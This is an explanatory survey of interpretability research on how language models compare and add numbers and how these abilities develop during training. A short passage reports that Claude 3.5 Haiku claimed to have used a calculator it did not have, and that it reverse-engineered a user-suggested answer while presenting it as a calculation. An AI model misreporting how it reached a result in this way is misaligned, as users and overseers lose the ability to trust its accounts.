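A model's internal activity may encode which of two numbers is larger even when the model answers incorrectly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion weights questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal activity identified the larger number in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

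The researchers also trained classifiers to estimate the size of each number separately. When two numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other, comparing these estimates was no better than guessing at which was larger. The classifiers trained to pick the larger number usually did better, and in four of the models much better. So the models' activity contains more precise information than two rough sizes, although the experiment doesn't show whether that information comes from the digits.

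The gap in accuracy between the classifiers and the models' answers probably exaggerates how much the models encode about which number is larger, because the classifiers were trained on this exact task while the models saw one worked example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent. Adding a training objective meant to make the comparison easier to read from the models' activity raised it to 95 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether changing the representation during a comparison would change the answer.

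The form of the question can matter as much as the numbers. Cacioli reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 50 per cent when it had to choose between plain numbers labelled A and B, but over 97 per cent on a different set of comparison prompts. Cacioli attributes the first result to a failure to access the numbers' sizes, but the second result makes a problem with the labels seem more likely.

Unrelated associations may also interfere with comparisons. In 2024, several language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The research lab Transluce examined the neurons behind this answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found groups associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce switched those neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

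This fits the idea that a model answers wrongly when unhelpful components outweigh useful ones. But the model may simply have compared 11 with 8 as whole numbers, in which case the neurons for dates and verses would be one sign of that reading rather than its cause. Today's leading models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they no longer have trouble with this question. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that answers without such reasoning, still had difficulty with mixed notation. It got 94 per cent of Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons right and had the most trouble when the two numbers were close.

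## Are the same pathways used outside plain sums, and can the model describe them?

Most sums in the text a language model processes take a form other than "36 + 59 =", such as numbers in a table, a story or a line of code, often with no plus sign. Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models reuse some of their components for plain sums in these cases. When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, however, Haiku describes a different method from the one researchers traced.

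### Addition without a plus sign

Lindsey and colleagues looked at ordinary text that activates Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature, the lookup entry for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Often there was a hidden reason to expect a 5:

| Text | What has to be added | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | A start at minute 6 and a duration of 38 to 39 minutes | Minute 45 |
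| Cost column in a business table | $26,880 and a monthly rise of nearly $9,000 | $35,820 |
| Citation of the journal *Polymer* | Volume 36 and the year 1959 | 1995 |

In the cost column, the relevant digits are presumably the thousands, since 26 + 9 = 35.

The citation reads "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", and Haiku has to supply 995. *Polymer* dates from 1960 and numbers its volumes by year, so:

year of publication = (founding year − 1) + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995

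The number 59 does not appear in the citation. In the attribution graph, it comes from two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. These combine with five kinds of feature that also appear in plain sums, including "_6 + _9", "about 36 + about 60" and "the sum ends in 95".

The researchers then changed the lookup feature in Haiku itself. These were the most likely continuations:

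| Change | Continuations after "1" |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "_6 + _9" | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| Replace "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

Suppressing the feature changed the last digit but kept the year in the 1990s, much as it kept the answer to 36 + 59 roughly the right size. Replacing the feature is a better test because we can predict a particular wrong answer. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should end in 8, and Haiku gave 1998. That should not have happened if Haiku had simply memorised the date of volume 36.

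For the other two texts, the evidence shows only that the feature was active. The graphs also don't show how Haiku detects that a citation requires addition or how it selects the numbers to add.

### When the sum is only a step

In a longer calculation, the model has to use a sum without writing it as the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with the correct value, 27.

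The feature for 4 + 5 raises the score of 9, which would be right for a plain sum but is wrong here. It also helps activate a multiplication feature for 3 × 9, which supports 27. The 4 + 5 feature's output to the residual stream can match both the stored vector for 9 and the input that the "3 × 9" feature reads, so other features have to make 27 score higher than 9. One group of these responds to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. It strengthens both lookup features and activates another feature that marks 9 as an intermediate result.

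That last feature also lowers the score of 9, but only weakly. The strongest negative influences on 9 come from error nodes, which represent the part of Haiku's activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graph therefore explains what raises the score of 27 better than it explains why 9 scores lower. Lindsey and colleagues also did not back up this graph with an intervention, although they did for *Polymer*.

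The evidence for an intermediate sum is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues tested how it answers "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round an internal circle of twelve months.

They showed this by copying the part of the residual stream that holds the result from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months led Llama to answer February. This kind of swap worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions about months correctly. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into a plain sum, led it to answer 14 (or sometimes 114), never a month. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them into a sum produced different numbers, so the model still had the full total at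 that point.

Some wrong answers came from the conversion. On "twenty months after October", Llama gives the wrong month, but copying its internal result into a plain sum can reveal the correct total, 30. In such tests on month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the correct total appeared 63 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the questions alone would suggest that the addition had failed.

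### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked whether Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B use the same neurons for a calculation written in symbols, as a word problem and in Python. For each operation and format, they ranked neurons using 100 correctly answered prompts and tested them on up to 100 more. The proportion of neurons shared across the three formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

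The shared neurons, which were necessary and nearly sufficient within the late MLPs, also tended to keep their roles across formats. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9 per cent received exactly the same types of heuristic label in all three formats, compared with 5.2 per cent expected by chance. For subtraction, 23.5 per cent did, compared with 0.9 per cent expected by chance. Many roles still shifted somewhat with the format.

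The format still affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 96.9 per cent of the available multiplications right in Python, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent as word problems. To investigate such differences, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model solved in Python or words but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one.

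Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Division improved by about 90 per cent when the activity came from word problems, but less consistently when it came from code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the shared neurons being in the wrong state, rather than from the model using different neurons. The experiment can't show why they were in that state. From layer 16 onward, the copied activity may already contain much of the answer, so copying it could correct an error regardless of its earlier cause. The result does show that later layers can use these neurons' output in the same way, whether it came from words, code or symbols.

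The earlier steps probably differ more, which would explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted version of Llama-3-8B could do plain sums but not word problems or Python. A word problem may need extra processing to identify the numbers and the operation before the model calculates with many of the same late neurons.

### Calculation and grammar

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each task they used 500 pairs of prompts, such as "2 * 12 + 3" (27) and "13 − 4 + 9" (18). They estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the model's preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer, and kept the top 2.5 per cent of connections as the circuit.

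They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. The model ran on the original prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carried its activity from the paired prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserved the full preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it did no better than the paired prompt. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit found from | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out an expression | Choosing "is" or "are" |
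|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit found from arithmetic written in words, such as "two times twelve plus three", works as well on arithmetic written in digits as the circuit found from digits. Neither circuit helps the model choose between "is" and "are". This suggests that the model uses shared components for calculation in both formats and largely separate ones for grammar.

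The separation is less clean in the other direction. The grammar circuit scored 0.24 on calculations in digits, two-fifths of the calculation circuit's score. The spelling circuit scored 0.48, although turning "2 * 12 + 3" into words requires no calculation. Perhaps it includes connections that both tasks need to carry the numbers to the end of the prompt. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well and the separation between arithmetic and language remained.

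In another task, the model had to choose which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. The circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on full calculations in Qwen3-8B. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may not work through an expression in the order people learn at school. Haiku does seem to have used 4 + 5 before multiplying by 3, but it is a different model, and the brackets made the order explicit.

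These results fit the *Polymer* example. Predicting the year in a citation requires addition even though the citation is ordinary text, while choosing between "is" and "are" does not. Which pathways the model uses seems to depend more on what the task requires than on whether the prompt looks like mathematics. Kisako and colleagues' circuits treat each MLP as a single unit, so they can't show whether digits and words use the same neurons inside it. Naganna and colleagues' results suggest that, in the Llama-3 models, digits and words share many of these neurons.

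The evidence for this reuse comes from Haiku, released in 2024, and from open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku's reuse of addition features emerged with scale, although Llama-3.2-1B already shares neurons between formats. None of these studies examined the strongest models of 2026, and it is not yet known whether those models add in the same way.

### Haiku's account of its own method

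Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers also traced the answer 95 in this longer prompt. They found the same features for the operands, the lookup step and the sum as in the plain prompt, so the change of wording doesn't explain the mismatch. Part of the model's explanation resembles the graph, which includes a lookup for 6 + 9. But in the graph, the tens digit comes from a rough estimate of the whole sum, with no separate carry step.

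The researchers' explanation is that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written in its training text. The parallel pathways formed as training adjusted its weights until it gave correct sums, and nothing in training required the explanations to describe those pathways.

When a person explains a subject well, we can usually infer that they understand it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that this inference is much less safe for language models, because the mechanisms behind one ability need not support the other. For example, Haiku's reply is a good explanation of how to add 36 and 59 but a poor description of how Haiku added them.

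One exchange can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show where the explanation came from, since Lindsey and colleagues report tracing the answer, not the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after the answer, and that the text alone can't show whether this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Haiku might have used "_6 + _9" to write "6+9=15" without being able to describe the feature, or it might have reconstructed the whole method from the question and the answer. Nothing in this example suggests that Haiku had an accurate account and concealed it.

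The case also leaves open whether models can report on other internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a model, and the model could sometimes detect and name the concept. But detecting the insertion may require only a mechanism for spotting anomalies, and the researchers found no evidence of a general ability to answer arbitrary questions about internal processes. Explaining how the model computed a sum would require something closer to that general ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their own mechanisms, and whether a model's access to its own internals helps it explain them better than other models trained to do so.

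### Sums in written steps

The school method can become part of the calculation if the model writes it out before answering. Once "carry the 1" is in the text, attention heads can bring that 1 to the position where the model adds 3 and 5. Haiku gave its explanation after answering 95, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

A model that writes out its working still has to produce each result, such as the 15 in 6 + 9 = 15, and it may use the same internal pathways to do so. Merullo and colleagues' sheep problem suggests that written reasoning can remain intact when the arithmetic it depends on fails.

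Lindsey and colleagues traced individual steps in Haiku's written reasoning. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that Haiku did compute it from the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

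In a third case, the last step was to multiply a cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it gave as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. Haiku divided correctly but presented the result as a cosine, so a written step can depend on real arithmetic and still misdescribe it.

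Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether later steps in a written solution depend on earlier ones. They took correct solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Gemma-2-9B-IT ended with a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time. In 94.5 per cent of cases, it reached the right answer without commenting on the change. On harder multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

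Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation they could explain to task difficulty. The kind of change seems to matter too, at least on the harder arithmetic, where the error rate was no more than about 24 per cent when they inserted misleading statements instead of wrong numbers. The broad pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a DeepSeek model with extra training in reasoning followed altered steps less often.

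The experiment helps show which numbers a model uses as it continues. On easy problems, Gemma could apparently return to the numbers in the question, while on harder ones it more often relied on the altered result. Jia and Mu did not test how it calculated with those numbers. The lookup and magnitude features found in bare sums could plausibly explain each written step, but that explanation is untested in these models.

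## Does the balance between pathways shift gradually during training?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from finished models. Each training step adjusts a model's weights slightly to improve its predictions on a batch of text, and a large model goes through many thousands of steps. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points during training. Researchers can use these to see how the mechanisms for arithmetic developed.

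It is easy to confuse when a pathway appears, when it begins to affect the answer, and how its weight changes relative to the other pathways. Weight here means the pathway's contribution to the score of the right answer. Researchers can study when a pathway appears by looking for its neurons or features at each checkpoint, but finding out when it begins to affect the answer takes an intervention such as ablation. A last-digit pathway could appear early, affect answers from then on, and still supply a growing share of the score for the rest of training.

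The best evidence of a gradual shift between mechanisms comes from a tiny network that learned only modular addition. In language models, the components used for arithmetic also seem to develop gradually, but researchers do not yet appear to have tracked the balance between the pathway that estimates a sum's rough size and the one that computes its last digit.

### A gradual change behind a sudden one

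Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on a fixed 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training questions, when its accuracy on unseen questions rose quite suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

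The finished network adds by using circles and relies on just five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could therefore split the network's scores at any earlier point in training into the part that used those frequencies and everything else. They measured the network's loss, or prediction error, with each part removed. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the general method works alone. *Excluded loss* removes them and tests the network on its training questions, so it shows how well the network could do from memory.

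| Passes through the training questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorised its training questions. In the long middle phase its answers hardly changed, but the rising excluded loss shows that it was relying less on memory and more on the circles. On unseen questions, the memorised part presumably kept adding points to wrong numbers, which would have hidden the general method until the last phase removed the memorised part.

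Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks a network's weights. Weight decay favours the circles because they can produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. With enough training questions, the delay disappeared and the losses on seen and unseen questions fell together.

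A language model trains on far more varied text and rarely sees the same passage thousands of times, so there is less reason to expect a long period of pure memorisation. The method also depends on knowing the final mechanism, so if the network had briefly used some other general method, excluded loss would have counted it as memorisation.

### How frequencies compete

At the start of training, a network's random weights contain a little of every frequency. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) compares these frequencies to competing species and finds that a frequency is more likely to survive if its initial signal is strong or if its initial gradient is large, meaning that the first training steps change it quickly.

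*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how several frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how far its waves are out of step. Weight decay later prunes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

The training method also affects how many frequencies a network spreads its work across. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts how many of its strongest frequencies a network needs to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy on test questions. Networks trained by standard backpropagation with the Adam optimiser needed 6.7 on average, while networks trained on the same task with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

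These frequencies compete with each other, and a network can often do without one if it has enough others. The pathways for 36 + 59 don't compete in this way, because the model needs both the rough size and the last digit of the sum. Modular addition wraps round, so there is no overall size to estimate. Small networks show that training can shift reliance from one component to another, but they don't show which way it shifts when a language model learns to add.

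### The heuristic neurons of Pythia-6.9B

Nikankin and colleagues made the most direct study of arithmetic across the training of a general language model. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose checkpoints are public, and examined 13 of them, spaced 10,000 steps apart from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the first checkpoint at which the model was reasonably good at arithmetic.

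Some neurons in the finished model follow a recognisable rule, such as firing for results between 150 and 180. The share of these neurons that already followed the same rule at earlier checkpoints rose gradually through training.

Earlier versions of the model might also have used neurons that later lost their roles. To test how much these mattered, the team measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons and once with only those that the final model shares. The shared neurons supplied 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution on average. The other neurons contributed less and gradually fell out of use.

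Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of a different mechanism by repeating their ablation test at each checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered problems per operation. Removing neurons whose rules fitted a problem always lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, as it did in the finished model. They conclude that the bag of heuristics develops steadily, without appearing abruptly or replacing another mechanism, and suggest the model may learn simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them.

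The results support steady development from step 23,000 onwards, but about 16 per cent of training was over by then. A different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before that point. In the network that learned modular addition, the phase of pure memorisation lasted for less than 4 per cent of training.

Comparing checkpoints with the final model also makes a gradual trend likely. If a network's weights change slowly, a late checkpoint will resemble the finished model more than an early one does, whatever the network is learning. The rising share shows neurons settling into their final roles, but it is only weak evidence of whether the model once had a different mix of rules.

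An average can hide sudden changes as well. If a thousand neurons each acquired a rule in a single jump, but at different times, the share with their final rules would still rise smoothly. The labels could also make a gradual change look sudden, because a neuron needs at least 60 per cent overlap with a rule to be labelled with it. A neuron whose overlap rose slowly from 59 to 61 per cent would seem to have acquired the rule all at once.

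The ablation results show that the heuristic neurons were necessary at every checkpoint tested. The results are less useful for measuring how the neurons' importance changed, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Removing only 5 or 10 neurons makes a trend easier to see, but each checkpoint was tested on problems it could already solve, so the problems may have become harder as the model improved.

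The study doesn't give separate curves for rules about a number's range and rules about its last digit, which is its biggest gap on the question of balance. Even if range rules had supplied three-quarters of the support for right answers at step 23,000 and only half by the end, the same neurons could still have settled gradually into their roles, and removing them could still have ruined the model's answers throughout.

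### When numbers acquire their last digits

A model can't use a number's last digit until it represents that digit in a usable form. Fu and colleagues tracked how this representation developed in a transformer with about 300 million weights as it learned from ordinary text. They measured the strength of the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors for number tokens, and how well a simple classifier could read the numbers' remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Both rose smoothly throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

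They also trained the same kind of model on altered text to find out where the last-digit information comes from. The table shows how well a classifier could then identify a number's last digit (0 is chance):

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another passage | 28.8 |
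| Each number replaced by one drawn at random | About 0 |

The model seems to learn about last digits from several sources, including nearby words, other numbers in the passage and the wider context. This may partly explain the smooth rise, since no single source provides all the information. The last-digit features it learns also help with later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on unaltered text learned markedly faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

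This is evidence about when the components of a last-digit pathway become available. It doesn't show when the model begins using them to add, or how much they contribute compared with an estimate of size.

The pattern may not hold for every model either. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds wave-like number vectors in many widely used open models, but not the same pattern in OLMo 2 32B. This is inconvenient for research on training, because the OLMo 2 models have public checkpoints and training data. In the models that follow the pattern, less precise number vectors accounted for some arithmetic errors, and adjusting those vectors to fit the pattern improved accuracy.

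### Learning addition without reading text first

Zhou and colleagues tested what pretraining on text contributes by training a copy of GPT-2 XL from random weights on addition alone. It got 94.44 per cent of unseen sums right, compared with 99.74 per cent for the pretrained version. It lacked strong short waves, so its wrong answers were often off by just one.

That copy seems to have relied on an estimate of size that was usually precise enough to pick the right number. The smaller GPT-2 did much worse when trained from scratch, at 53.95 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then gave it token vectors from a pretrained model and kept these fixed, while all the other weights started at random. It learned much faster and reached 100 per cent in each of five runs.

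The most natural explanation is that pretraining supplied the last-digit information and the small model quickly learned to use it. If so, the magnitude pathway can develop from addition training alone, while the last-digit pathway benefits from pretraining on text. But the rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the small model has the same two pathways.

Fu and colleagues found that transformers can learn last-digit features without pretraining. They trained models with 300 million weights from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. The models' vectors for numbers developed clear waves of period 2, 5 and 10, and classifiers could read the corresponding remainders from them almost perfectly.

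The difference lies in what each output token requires. In 147,255 + 300,900, the last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,155, so the model has to write 155 in the last token and carry the 1. Each output token is a remainder on division by 1,000, just as each digit in column addition is a remainder on division by 10. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000 exactly, this remainder also determines the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and total fits into one token, the model never has to drop a leading digit, so training doesn't push it to compute these remainders. In that case, the results depended on the optimiser and the random start. With the Muon optimiser, the waves had unrelated periods, and classifiers did little better than chance. With AdamW, one run eventually grokked and another never learned to solve unseen sums.

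The base of the number system matters for the same reason. Networks trained on addition in base 15 developed features for remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. The balance between pathways may therefore depend on the training text and how a model splits up numbers, as well as how long it has trained.

### Which digits and skills come first

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers learn the digits of a sum in the opposite order to children, who start with the ones column because carries move upwards from there. The networks had about 10 million weights and were trained on sums such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1,740, with a separate token for each digit. They learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones. The order stayed the same when the networks had to write the answer backwards,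 starting with the ones digit.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by how well a single digit predicts the answer. If the first number starts with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so that digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. But if the first number ends in 9, the answer is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three numbers are random. A network that learns simple correlations will therefore find one for the thousands digit but none for the last digit.

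Suppose the network has already computed that the ones column carries a 3. The four ones digits must then add up to between 30 and 36, so the answer cannot end in 7, 8 or 9. Each of the four digits now gives some information about the last digit.

This account predicts that a network unable to learn the higher digits will also fail to learn the lower ones. The researchers tested this by replacing the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of steps, the network predicted most of the lower digits hardly better than chance. Because the random digits might themselves have disrupted training, the researchers also tried keeping the correct digit but giving the network no training signal for it. The error rate on the three lower digits again stayed near 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

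Networks with up to 100 million weights learned the digits in the same order, and so did Pythia-1B when the researchers trained it further on these sums. When multiplying by a single digit, however, the networks learned the ones digit early, while learning the other digits from highest to lowest. In 345,901 × 8, the last digit depends only on 1 × 8, so the pattern is easy to find.

For addition, these results agree with those from GPT-2 XL trained from scratch. Both suggest that a model trained only on sums learns to approximate the total before it learns to get the last digit exactly right. But Zhao and colleagues measured only the networks' answers, and a wrong last digit doesn't show which pathway produced the other digits. The order could also be different in a model that has already learned about last digits from text.

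Learning one skill can temporarily damage another. A network learning to compare four-digit numbers soon did well on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. Around step 200 it got worse at them, apparently because it was learning to answer "=" when digits matched, and the other three digits in these pairs did match. It later learned to do both. A curve for one pathway might therefore fall for a while even if the model ends up using that pathway more.

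In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) compared the order in which a language model learns math skills with an American school curriculum. They tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B on problems covering 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade. After 28,000 steps, the model was best at a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it was about as good at two first-grade skills involving word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began to do well at calculating squares and cubes, a sixth-grade skill.

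The early part resembles the school order, but the model learned squares and cubes before many skills that schools teach earlier. It may have seen small squares and cubes often enough to remember them. Its general command of language was also changing, since early checkpoints often just repeated the question. Only seven of the 44 skills ever reached 30 per cent accuracy, so the comparison covers a small part of the curriculum. It also provides no evidence about the mechanisms inside the model.

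### Three strategies for comparing countries

A related task shows more clearly how one strategy replaces another. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. A model could choose the name that appeared more often in its training data (France), the name in a particular position in the question, or the country with the larger area (Brazil).

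The researchers estimated how far each strategy explained a model's choices at each checkpoint. They fitted a formula that predicts whether the model will choose the first country:

tendency to choose the first = *p* + *f* × log(mentions of first ÷ mentions of second) + *v* × log(area of first ÷ area of second)

Here *p* represents a preference for one position, *f* a preference for familiar names, and *v* the use of the actual areas. They then removed one term at a time. The worse the formula then predicted the model's choices, the more important they judged the removed strategy to be.

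Models with 163 million weights relied first on familiarity, which peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. When example comparisons made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, the models next relied on position, then developed the right method around step 2,500. With 0.01 per cent or none, they moved on to position but never developed the right method. With 1 per cent, they went straight from familiarity to the right method.

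The uneven frequency of names in ordinary text seems to cause the early phase. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned countries about equally often, the models relied much less on familiarity and learned the right method sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although selecting the passages may also have changed the text in other ways.

The OLMo 2 models, which learned from ordinary text without added examples, went through the phases in the same order. The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never got beyond the position phase. The 13-billion version moved on to the right method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. In the largest model, a phase was missing on some of the 18 kinds of question tested, but the order was largely the same.

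The shift was also gradual in that the old strategy lost influence but never quite disappeared after a new one became dominant. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar name.

The study tracks the relative importance of strategies across checkpoints, as a study of addition would need to. But it infers those strategies from the model's choices rather than measuring contributions inside the model. The strategies also often favour different answers, so one has to lose influence for another to gain it. When a model adds 36 and 59, however, rough size and last digit both favour 95, so training could strengthen both at once.

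### Overlapping waves in children's addition

The psychologist Robert Siegler described a similar succession of strategies in children. A young child working out 3 + 9 may count everything from 1, count on from 9, turn the sum into 10 + 2, or remember the answer. Siegler found that a child typically uses several of these strategies during the same period, whereas older accounts often treated them as stages, each replacing the last. A child may even solve the same sum in different ways on different days.

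In the overlapping-waves theory, which Siegler set out in the 1996 book *Emerging Minds*, children change how often they use each strategy as they develop. Counting everything becomes rarer, counting on becomes common and later declines, and remembering the answer gradually becomes the main strategy. If we plot each strategy's frequency against age, the curves look like overlapping waves.

The comparison of countries fits this theory quite well, since several strategies coexist and their importance rises and falls. So does the slow shift in modular addition from memorizing answers to calculating with circles, although children move in the opposite direction, towards remembered answers. The theory is harder to apply to a language model's ordinary addition. A child usually uses one strategy for each problem, whereas a model adds the contributions of many components in a single pass. The weight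 of a strategy is therefore the share of problems on which a child uses it, but in a model it is a share of the score within each problem.

One pathway also need not decline as another develops. A model that computes the last digit exactly still needs an estimate of the sum's size, whereas a child who remembers that 3 + 9 is 12 has no reason to count. Memorised answers in a model would be more like one of Siegler's strategies, because calculation could replace them entirely.

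Siegler's work also shows that averages can hide a mix of strategies. In a 1987 study, children's average solution times suggested that they always counted on from the larger number. When Siegler asked them how they had solved each problem, they reported doing so only about a third of the time. An average over all sums could mislead researchers about a language model in the same way, for example if the model has memorized 2 + 2 but calculates 36 + 59.

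### How to measure the balance

To settle whether the balance shifts, researchers would have to measure each pathway's share of the correct answer's score at every checkpoint. For pathway *k* at checkpoint *t*:

weight(*k*, *t*) = points that *k* adds to the right answer ÷ points that all pathways add to it

The points should count only the advantage over the average candidate. Here is an invented example with three pathways:

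| Training step | Size | Last digit | Memorised answers | Share from size | Share from last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 80,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 143,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The magnitude pathway adds more points at each checkpoint, although its share falls from 75 to 42 per cent. A study that tested only whether the pathway was present, or whether the model depended on it, would miss that shift.

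Researchers would need a way to identify the pathways that doesn't depend on the final model. They could use the filters that Zhou and colleagues used to separate long waves (rough size) from short ones (last digit). These filters would work at any checkpoint, even if a pathway's computation had moved from one neuron to another. They would not separate out memorised answers, which could contain both kinds of wave. To identify those, researchers could compare sums that are common in the training text with sums that never appear in it.

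To capture indirect effects, researchers would also have to remove each pathway separately, then both together, and check whether the resulting losses followed the same trend as the shares. They should test the same sums, including those the model gets wrong, at every checkpoint so that a change in the problems isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

Answering this would require checkpoints that start before the model can add and are close together early in training. The public OLMo 2 checkpoints start too late, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of the smallest model's training. They found that familiarity was already dominant on most tasks within 200 steps. Examining several training runs separately would also help, because changes that are abrupt in each run but happen at different times would look gradual in an average.

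The shift would be gradual if the pathways' shares moved steadily over many checkpoints in each run, and abrupt, at that resolution, if most of the movement fell between two neighbouring checkpoints. The model could also get better at addition without any shift in the balance, if both pathways grew stronger while their shares stayed level.
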